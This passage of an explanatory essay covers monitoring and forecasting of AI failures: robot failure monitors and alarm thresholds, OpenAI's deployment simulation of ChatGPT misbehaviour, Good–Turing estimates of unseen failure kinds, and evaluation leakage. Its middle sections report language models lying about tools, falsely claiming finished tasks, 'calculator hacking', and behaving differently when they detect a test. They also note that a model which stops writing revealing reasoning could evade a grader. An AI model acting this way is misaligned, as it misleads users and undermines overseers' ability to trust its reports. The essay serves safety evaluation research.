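Another approach trains the monitor only on successful episodes, which avoids having to choose which failures to include. The monitor then flags whatever is unfamiliar. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) estimates how likely the policy's internal summary of the current scene would be in a successful episode, and assigns a high failure score if it would be very unlikely.

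However, an unfamiliar scene can be harmless. FIPER, the monitor of Römer and colleagues, therefore requires two signs of trouble at once:

- The scene is unfamiliar. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each scene into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful episodes. The second network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar scenes.
- The policy is unsure what to do. The monitor asks the policy for many possible next movements and measures how widely they scatter. Two tight clusters, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, count as less uncertain than movements spread out everywhere.

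The monitor adds up each signal over a short recent period and raises the alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. In its simplest form, the method for setting a threshold has four steps:

1. Record M successful episodes that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Find the highest score that each of them reached at any moment.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate δ, and sort the M highest scores from lowest to highest.
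4. Use the score in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 50 successes and δ at 10%, the position is 45.9, which rounds up to 46. Another successful episode under the same conditions sets off the alarm only if its highest score ranks among the top five of the 51. By the same rank argument as for regimes, the chance of a false alarm is therefore 5/51, or 9.8%.

A fixed threshold can miss early signs of failure because scores often start low and rise during normal episodes. A common variant lets the threshold follow the average successful score over time:

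threshold at time t = average score at t + q × typical spread at t

The number q comes from ranking successful episodes by how far each rises above the average at its worst moment, in units of the typical spread. Because the ranking uses the worst moment, the guarantee covers the whole episode. Separate thresholds for each moment would not provide this guarantee, since an episode with many moments has many chances to cross one.

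This argument does not involve failures. A monitor that gave every episode a random score would satisfy the guarantee, and with δ at 10% it would catch about 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues say that their guarantee concerns recognising successes, and that a guarantee about failures would require data on failures.

They tested FIPER on five tasks, averaging over values of δ from 1% to 10%:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
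|---|---|---|
| Both signals, fixed threshold | 59% | 13% |
| Both signals, threshold that follows the average | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal, threshold that follows the average | 98% | 82% |

The rules in the top two rows flagged more than 10% of successes, even though the guarantee applies to them. This is consistent with the proof, because the researchers had deliberately changed something in most test episodes, such as the size of the blocks. They also reused the training episodes to set the thresholds, which they acknowledge the strict proof does not allow. In the two real-world tasks they had only ten successful episodes, too few for the four-step method to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

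The rule that caught 91% of failures has no guarantee. Römer and colleagues chose both the rule and the length of the recent period based on performance on the same five tasks. The test failures therefore influenced the monitor's design, even though none was in its training data.

The simulated tests of Bhardwaj and colleagues show what can happen to such monitors on a new task. These are episode-level AUROCs:

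| Monitor | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FIPER's unfamiliar-scene signal | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER's uncertain-policy signal | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Progress monitor | 0.909 | 0.900 |

FAIL-Detect and the progress monitor score almost the same on familiar tasks, but FAIL-Detect does much worse on unseen ones, probably because even a successful attempt at a new task looks unfamiliar. By contrast, being behind schedule or unsure what to do is a sign of trouble in many tasks. This pattern may not hold generally, since FAIL-Detect's score fell much less, if at all, on the real robot.

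Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantee depends on matching conditions. The warehouse engineer could restore such a guarantee in a new warehouse by recording successful episodes there and recalculating the threshold. But if normal work there is unusual by her monitor's measure, those episodes will score higher and raise the threshold. The monitor may then miss failures it would have caught before, and the calculation can't detect this because it uses only successes.

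## Can failures that nobody has named be forecast before release?

Monitors for robots and software agents can learn from records of past runs. A company about to release a new language model has no records of that model in real use, and the model may misbehave in ways that earlier ones never did. The company would like to name these new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often each will occur, which are different tasks from flagging a failure in a single conversation. OpenAI researchers tried to do both in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

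### Replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, the new model answers messages that real users sent to an older one:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit that searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the company's list.
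4. Add any new kinds to the list. For each kind, write instructions that tell another language model, the grader, how to recognise it, and freeze them. The share of simulated responses that the grader marks is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

If the grader for hateful content marks 20 of 200,000 simulated responses, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

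Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories on their list, eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it had not. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

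Real conversations have the advantage of not looking like tests. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99 to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

### Three hypotheses

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, meaning that they wrote them down before seeing the outcomes:

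| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The simulation forecasts rates better than assuming that the previous model's rates will continue | Not supported (p = 0.66) |
| The simulation forecasts rates better than OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts | Better on 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of responses | Consistent with the audit, which found none |

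The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good.

The result against the existing tests is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two errors in the figures for the competing methods. Correcting these errors made both comparisons less favourable to the simulation:

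| Version of the analysis | p against the previous model's rates | p against the existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts from April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Because the correction came late, Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 should not count as confirmation. The only forecasts made before the release supported neither comparison.

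The outcome also depended heavily on a few categories. The preregistered score for a forecast p, when K of N real responses show the behaviour, is

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. An error of the same proportion costs more for a common behaviour than for a rare one, so common behaviours dominate the average. These three categories had the largest effect on the comparison with the previous model's rates (all figures are per 100,000 responses):

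| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted lying about tools very well and the other two categories badly. Without the made-up facts category, its average score would have been better than that of the previous model's rates.

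The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, over all three forecast releases. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that distinguishes common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

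The simulation was a better forecast than the previous model's rates for 8 of the 11 categories of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because using the previous model's rates means forecasting no change. Such a forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

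The results on the direction of change are more useful, since repeating the old rates doesn't predict a direction. Over the three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the existing tests for 7. Three of the existing tests' six errors were on extremist content, where they had found no violations by any model and so could not show a change.

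### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from the period they studied. They simulated GPT-5.1 with conversations from GPT-5 and concluded from this that their audit would have found the behaviour before release.

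Calculator hacking is therefore a single held-out failure, and the audit detected it. This shows that old conversations can contain requests that trigger a failure the old model never showed. But the researchers call the result only "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The check was also retrospective, so the researchers already knew what to look for. Even if we treat calculator hacking as a random draw from new kinds of failure, one success in one trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only detection rates below 5%.

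Calculator hacking had a name and a grader by the time of GPT-5.4, but the forecast of its rate was still 21 times too low. The behaviour became more than three times as common as it had been in the previous model, while the forecast implied a large drop, from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation should have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software for generating responses differed from the software that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this.

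Tools create a harder problem because their results depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They then asked a third model to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator was given access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. This is encouraging, but a simulation that looks realistic can still give the wrong rate for a rare behaviour.

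### When an audit finds nothing

The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit is sensitive, this result suggests that GPT-5.4 has none, but it isn't evidence that the audit is sensitive. When a release contains no new failure, a perfect audit and an audit that never finds anything give the same result.

Suppose a good audit finds 90% of new kinds of failure, a poor one finds 10%, and a release has a 30% chance of containing one new kind. The good audit will then find nothing 73% of the time, and the poor one 97% of the time. If someone starts out thinking their audit is equally likely to be good or poor, finding nothing should lower their probability that it is good from 50% to 43%.

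The preregistered threshold of 0.003% doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from a calculation about sample size. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of responses will appear about 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds this common, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The researchers assume that the audit finds every new kind that appears at least ten times. So the calculation shows that new behaviours this common would almost certainly be in the sample, but not that the audit would recognise them.

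Comparing audits from before and after release doesn't test this assumption either if both miss the same things. For example, the grader for made-up facts looks for cases where the model's written reasoning indicates that a claim is false. If a future model stopped writing such reasoning, it could deceive users just as often yet appear to have improved.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using language models to find unknown misbehaviour from how users respond to it. Users may complain about something that no auditor thought to look for, although they can't complain about a deception they haven't noticed.

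OpenAI could also test the audit directly by hiding each of the 20 known categories from it in turn and checking whether it rediscovers the hidden one. If it found all 20, and these were a random sample of possible kinds of failure, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would be 86% instead of 5%. But the sample would not be random, because it would include only kinds that somebody has already noticed.

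### How likely is the next failure to be of an unseen kind?

A record of past failures can show how likely new kinds of failure are, even though it contains none of them. Good (1953) published a method for estimating this likelihood in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the main formula to Alan Turing. The two men had worked on it during the Second World War while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

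Good imagines a naturalist who catches N animals at random. If n₁ species appear exactly once in the catch, then

chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ n₁ / N

This works because an animal's species is missing from the rest of the catch only if that animal was the sole member of its species caught. That is true of n₁ of the N animals, so a share n₁/N of them would have been new to someone who had caught all the others. The idea is the same as leaving out one regime at a time, but here we leave out one episode at a time.

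The algebra is also short. Suppose that species i makes up a share pᵢ of all animals. The chance that it is missing from the catch and then turns up next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The chance that it appears exactly once in the catch is N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding these chances over all species gives the average chance of a new species and the average value of n₁:

average chance of a new species = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

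average value of n₁/N = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ. This factor is close to 1 for rare species, and common species contribute almost nothing to either sum.

Good applied the formula to a sample of 43,989 words from American newspapers, which contained 6,001 different words, 2,976 of which appeared only once. A foreigner who learned all 6,001 would still find about 6.7% of the words in further newspapers new. In a catch of 15,609 moths, only 35 species appeared once, so the chance that the next moth would belong to a new species was about 0.2%.

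Suppose the warehouse engineer has a log of 200 failures, in which 8 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind is about 8/200, or 4%. This limits how much new kinds can lower her monitor's average performance. If it catches 80% of familiar failures and misses every unfamiliar one, it will still catch about 77% overall. But that average may not be very reassuring if the unfamiliar failures are the most dangerous.

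A monitor may also need more than one example of a kind of failure to learn it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the idea from conditions a machine-learning system has never met to those it has met fewer than a chosen number of times. Good's formulas cover this case too. If 5 kinds appear exactly twice in the engineer's log, the chance that the next failure is of a kind seen at most once is about (8 + 2 × 5)/200, or 9%.

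With only 200 failures, these estimates are rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is about 0.61/N, which means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points for 200 failures. The error is usually smaller when few kinds appear only once, but it would be a mistake to treat 4% as clearly different from 2% or 7%. A guarantee for all possible populations is looser still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound by McAllester and Ortiz under which, with probability at least 1 − γ,

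error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √[ln(4/γ) / N]

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 36 percentage points. It takes 20,000 failures to bring it down to 3.6.

The estimate also depends on how the engineer divides failures into kinds. If she decides that 6 of her 8 single cases are variants of familiar kinds, the estimate drops from 4% to 1%. Counting repeated failures from one cause separately also makes the log look more complete than it is. For example, if a faulty gripper dropped 100 boxes in one afternoon, those 100 failures are not independent draws.

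### What the estimate leaves out

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of all unseen kinds but, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out, not the probability of each one. The engineer's 4% could be one unseen kind that accounts for 4% of failures, or 400 kinds that account for 0.01% each. The estimate also doesn't identify any of them.

It is possible to estimate how many new kinds will turn up if the record grows. Good and Toulmin (1956), in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, show that doubling a sample should add about

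n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

new species, where n₂ is the number of species seen twice, and so on. Efron and Thisted (1976) studied Shakespeare's vocabulary, in which 14,376 words appear once, 4,343 twice and 2,292 three times. With their counts, the formula predicts that an equal amount of new writing by Shakespeare would contain about 11,400 words not found in his known works. But beyond a doubling, the estimate quickly becomes unreliable unless one modifies it. Efron and Thisted also explain that no sample can give an upper limit on the total number of unseen words, because there could always be more that are extremely rare. They could give only a lower limit, of about 35,000 beyond the 31,534 known ones. The same must be true of kinds of failure.

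For a new release, the formula's most serious limitation is its assumption that the next failure comes from the same population as the recorded ones. Researchers could have used a record of GPT-5's failures to estimate how often GPT-5 would fail in new ways, but not how often GPT-5.1 would, because calculator hacking began with the new model.

Deployment simulation partly avoids this problem because the responses come from the new model, so one could apply the Good–Turing formula to the misbehaviour in them. But the conversations still come from users of the old model, and people may use a more capable model differently. To measure the effect of a poorer match, Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They warn that their results are not evidence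 that the method can handle a sudden change in model capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a long-running model had shown failures its evaluations missed.

### Failures too rare to appear

Even if nothing changes between the simulation and the release, a simulation can reveal only failures that occur in it. Suppose that a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

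1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So about nine times out of ten, the failure will not appear in the simulation. If users then have a billion conversations with the model, it will happen about 100 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release, the company would have to simulate about 30 million conversations.

Seeing a failure once may not be enough, because the audit also has to recognise it as a new kind. The researchers assumed reliable recognition only for kinds that appear at least ten times, which is a much stricter requirement:

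| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 1 million conversations contain it | Chance that they contain it ten times or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% | 54% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | Almost 0 |

OpenAI itself says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

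Testers can get around this limit for failures that somebody has already described. They can sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for it. Suppose the failure that happens once in 10 million conversations occurs only in the 1% that concern chemistry. Within that 1%, it happens once in 100,000 conversations, so a million simulated conversations about chemistry would contain about ten cases. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% then gives the rate for all conversations. But this works only if the company suspects chemistry in advance. If the failure occurs in conversations about cookery instead, the simulation will miss it. Testers can also extrapolate from small tests, as Jones and colleagues do, but they must still specify in advance which behaviour to measure.

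Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can uncover failures too rare to appear in a random sample. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs. A company therefore needs both red teaming and random sampling. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits. Even with all of these, a failure that is both very rare and unlike anything the testers think to try can go undetected until after release.

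## How should regimes be held out, and what spoils the test?

A regime left out of the training data can still influence the predictor and its reported score through developers' choices. Developers choose the predictor's settings, decide when to stop training, set the alarm threshold and pick which regimes to report. If they make any of these choices after seeing results on the held-out regime, the score will usually be higher than they should expect on the next new regime.

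### Choosing a model on the test regime

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for making image classifiers work in new domains, and some papers did not explain how they had chosen the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguished three ways of choosing:

- **Training-domain validation:** set aside a fifth of the images from every training domain, and keep the settings that do best on them.
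- **Leave-one-domain-out validation:** hold out each training domain in turn, and keep the settings with the best average on the held-out ones. The real test domain plays no part.
- **Oracle selection:** keep the settings that do best on images from the test domain itself.

They then trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight special methods, using the same networks and the same number of random settings for each. Whichever way they chose the settings, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of pictures in four styles. Tuning may not explain all of that lead, because they also used a larger network than much of the earlier work.

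The results on ColoredMNIST, where the link between colour and digit changes in the test domain, show how oracle selection can create a winner:

| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle selection | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation could produce a much better classifier, but only results from the test domain revealed which settings did so.

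The choice of stopping point can have the same effect. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares checkpoints from the same training runs. In one type of test, a combination of three techniques improved results by 2.0 percentage points when the researchers chose the checkpoint using data from the training domains, and by 7.6 points when they used data from the test domain. For one network in another type of test, the effect was a loss of 1.0 point or a gain of 2.8, depending only on this choice.

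Oracle selection is still in use. *PEER pressure* (2025) reports tuning its settings on the test data, and *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensors, includes oracle results but warns that they are not a valid benchmark. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the practice by arguing that developers rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from its new setting. This is a fair argument for regimes that developers can sample, but it doesn't cover failures that have never happened, because there is no data from them to check a model on.

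### The best of twenty

Suppose the engineer builds 20 variants of her monitor, all equally good on average over regimes. On any one regime, their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, partly because some variants happen to suit it and partly because she has a limited number of episodes. She tests all 20 on crushed packages and keeps the best. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

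expected excess = 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09

If the 20 variants average 0.84, the best one will score about 0.93, but it should do no better than the other 19 on the thirteenth regime. The gap between the best score and the average would be about 0.06 with 5 variants and 0.13 with 100. It is smaller if the variants are similar, because their scores then rise and fall together.

Retesting the winner on fresh crushed-package episodes removes the excess in its score that comes from limited data, but the score will still be too high to the extent that the winner suits crushed packages in particular.

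Choosing by the average over several regimes reduces both parts. If the variants' strengths on different regimes are unrelated, the excess is divided by the square root of the number of regimes, so it falls by 29% with two and 42% with three. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar effect on two large image collections, defining leakage as the gain in test accuracy from oracle selection over ordinary validation. Selecting on two test domains at once reduced the leakage by 24 to 53%, and selecting on three by 35 to 79%. These reductions roughly fit the calculation, although most of the leaks were under one percentage point to begin with.

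Yu and colleagues also studied a leak that occurs before any tuning. Image classifiers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% accuracy on held-out domains, while retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the success therefore came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. When the network had been pretrained on images without labels, retraining all of it did better than retraining the last layer, by 57.3% to 43.4%. A robot monitor built on a large pretrained model raises the same concern, because that model may have been trained on pictures of crushed packages.

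### Learning to recognise the test set

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much a test on fresh examples from the same source can miss. They studied detectors that flag images unlike those on which a classifier was trained. Developers often fit such detectors using examples from an outside dataset. Lee and Kang fitted each detector twice, once on half of the outside dataset that served as the test and once on other outside datasets only. Both versions faced the same test images, from the half that neither had used. These are average AUROCs for classifiers trained on two image collections:

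| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, test dataset used | ImageNet, test dataset held out | CIFAR-100, test dataset used | CIFAR-100, test dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| A weight for every feature | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting a weight for every feature raised the usual score by 0.14 but lowered the score on an unfamiliar dataset by 0.06. The detector had learned to recognise particular datasets. Without the first row for comparison, 0.747 might have looked like a modest success.

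For detectors that add up weighted features, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss:

loss of separation = length × (1 − cos θ)

Separation is the distance between the average scores of ordinary and outside images, in standard deviations. The length is the test dataset's distance from ordinary images in feature space, and θ is the angle between its direction and the average direction of the other outside datasets. If they all lie in the same direction, θ is zero and holding out the test dataset does not reduce separation. If θ is a right angle, a detector fitted on the other datasets cannot separate the test dataset from ordinary images. Across 274 combinations of features and networks, the predicted and measured losses in separation had a rank correlation of 0.97. But the formula requires examples from the test dataset, so nobody can apply it to a failure that has not occurred.

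Choosing a single constant was harmless when the researchers did it on a dataset reserved for validation. The gap between the two versions was then very close to zero on both benchmarks.

### Late choices of threshold and regime

Tuning the alarm threshold on the test regime doesn't change the AUROC, so the leak affects only the reported rates of caught failures and false alarms. Suppose soft packages always sag a little, and successful episodes with them score one standard deviation higher than other successful episodes. A threshold that gives 10% false alarms on the training regimes is 1.28 standard deviations above their average successful score. It is only 0.28 above the average for successful episodes with soft packages, so 39% of those episodes would set off the alarm. If the engineer resets the threshold using her test episodes, she can report a false alarm rate of 10% instead of 39%.

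She can fairly reset it if she uses only successes, because the robot will probably handle many soft packages safely before it crushes one. She should not use her 500 failures, since in real use she would have no failures of the new kind.

Choosing regimes after seeing the results can do more damage than tuning. If true scores vary between regimes with a standard deviation of 0.10, someone who tests on three regimes and reports only the best will overstate the average by about 0.085. A tester can do this unintentionally, for example by excluding a regime with poor results because its labels are doubtful, without checking for the same problem in regimes with good results. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) surveys tests of probes on unfamiliar data and finds that no two papers used the same combination of datasets, and that 54% tested only one type of change. These findings don't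 show that anyone picked favourable tests, but readers can't rule it out. Preregistering the list of regimes, as OpenAI preregistered its forecasts, would rule it out.

### A procedure

The following procedure avoids these leaks:

1. Define the regimes by mechanism before training anything. Write down which episodes belong to each, which regimes are close relatives and which score will decide the verdict.
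2. Put a few regimes away until the end.
3. Pick one of the others as the test regime, and remove it and its close relatives from the training data.
4. Choose the settings, stopping point and threshold by holding out each of the remaining regimes in turn.
5. Retrain on all the remaining regimes with those choices, and score the test regime once.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until each regime has served as the test.
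7. Score an untrained baseline and a few simple rules, such as a timer, on the same regimes.
8. Report every score, the worst score and the spread. Plot the average against the number of training regimes.
9. Freeze the method and test it once on the regimes from step 2.

Medical statisticians call this rotation internal–external cross-validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over a single split and specifies the same model-building steps in every round. If the engineer chose her sensors once, using all twelve regimes, information about each held-out regime would leak into the monitor tested on it. The settings may differ between rounds, so the scores describe her method of building monitors rather than one finished monitor.

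The evidence for the inner rotation in step 4 is mixed. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested whether settings that work on held-out training regimes also work best on a new one, using 64 settings per task. Zaveri developed a selection rule on two image collections. The rule kept the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation scores, then picked the one with the highest and steadiest scores on held-out training domains. Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to two new collections with 14 domains. It beat ordinary validation by an average of 0.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0), doing better on five domains and worse on nine, even though the settings it picked had better robustness scores on the training domains in all 14 cases.

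Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise found that leave-one-domain-out validation did slightly worse than ordinary validation. For ordinary training, the difference was 3.2 percentage points, but only 0.8 without ColoredMNIST. This may be because the inner rotation trains on one fewer domain and so selects settings that suit a smaller training set. Ordinary validation on the remaining regimes is therefore a reasonable substitute in step 4, since it doesn't leak either. The inner rotation is still useful for setting thresholds, because it shows how much false alarm rates change in an unfamiliar regime.

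Zaveri's study also illustrates why a method that looks best on the regimes used to develop it needs a test on others (step 9). After the main test, Zaveri compared ten selection rules on all four collections, choosing a rule on three and scoring it on the fourth. On average, the chosen rules did 0.4 points worse than ordinary validation.

Step 7 is easy to skip. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that 61% of the papers it surveyed left out strong baselines that learn from labels, and 46% left out strong baselines that do not. For step 8, *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict heart disease, recommends that researchers at least inspect how performance differs between hospitals. In machine learning, *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the standard deviation across held-out domains alongside the average.

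The plot in step 8 shows whether collecting more regimes is worthwhile. The engineer could train on two, four, eight and eleven regimes, keeping the total number of episodes fixed so that only the variety changes. If the curve is still rising at eleven, that suggests a twelfth would help. When Lee and Kang fitted their detectors on more outside datasets, the gap between the two versions kept shrinking up to the largest number available.

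### A forecast for the thirteenth regime

Suppose the engineer now rotates through all twelve of her regimes and gets these AUROCs, with crushed packages in second place:

0.94, 0.93, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.83, 0.81, 0.78, 0.73, 0.69, 0.67, 0.64

The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation s is 0.10. To forecast the next score, she has to allow for two uncertainties. The next regime will differ from the true mean with variance σ², and her estimate of the mean, which comes from K = 12 scores, has variance σ²/K. The variance of the difference between the next score and her mean is therefore σ²(1 + 1/K). She does not know σ and has to use s instead, so she replaces the bell curve's multiplier of 1.96 with one from Student's t distribution, which is 2.20 for twelve scores:

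95% prediction interval = 0.80 ± 2.20 × 0.10 × √(1 + 1/12) = 0.80 ± 0.23

Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 1. It is much wider than the 95% confidence interval for the mean, 0.74 to 0.86, which describes the average over all regimes, not the next one. Her original result was correct, but scores vary widely between regimes, and by this calculation the next one has only about a 12% chance of reaching 0.93.

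Medical researchers use nearly the same formula to combine studies. Their version, from *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009), separates sampling error from real differences between studies. With about a thousand episodes per regime, sampling error is so small that both versions give 0.57.

The interval assumes that the next regime comes from the same population as the twelve, which is doubtful for failures nobody has noticed yet. It also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which cannot be exactly right near 1. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, recommend converting each AUROC A to ln(A/(1 − A)), calculating the interval on that scale and converting back. For a heart-disease model tested in 25 medical practices, this changed the interval from 0.69–0.97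 to 0.67–0.92. For the engineer's scores, it gives 0.48 to 0.96, so the monitor could do no better than guessing on the next regime. The argument from ranks doesn't assume a bell curve, and gives a 1 in 13 chance that the next regime scores below 0.64.

The formula also assumes the twelve scores are independent, although any two monitors share ten of their eleven training regimes. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) shows that in ordinary cross-validation, overlap between training sets does not by itself make the estimate much more variable. That result applies to random splits of individual cases, though, and according to the paper, held-out scores alone can miss the uncertainty from retraining. Similarity between regimes is probably a bigger problem. If the twelve regimes were six pairs, each as similar as dented boxes and crushed packages, the engineer would have about six independent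 scores, and the lower limit would drop from 0.57 to about 0.52.

There is also a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because each score comes from a monitor trained on eleven regimes, while the final monitor will train on all twelve. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) notes that leaving out a whole source makes estimates slightly pessimistic for this reason, and that only new sources can reduce the bias.

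Even when the assumptions hold, "95%" describes the method's average coverage over many repetitions, so the engineer can't tell from it how much her own interval covers. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of such intervals. In one simulation with five studies, the best method covered 95% of true effects on average, but 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% and a few covered only 20 to 60%.

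Leaving out bad results also distorts the forecast. If she dropped her two lowest scores as unrepresentative, the lower limit would rise from 0.57 to 0.64. She also has no untouched regime left for step 9, so the next new kind of failure in the warehouse will have to be the final test.

### What it costs

With twelve regimes and 20 candidate settings, the full double rotation needs 12 × (20 × 11 + 1) = 2,652 training runs. This is manageable for a probe that learns from stored activations. For FourCastNet, the weather model in the storm experiment, the runs would take about 51 years at seven days each.

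There are cheaper versions:

| How the engineer chooses the settings | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Holding out each remaining regime in turn | 2,652 |
| Holding out the remaining regimes in three groups | 732 |
| Ordinary validation on the remaining regimes | 252 |
| Fixing them in advance | 12 |

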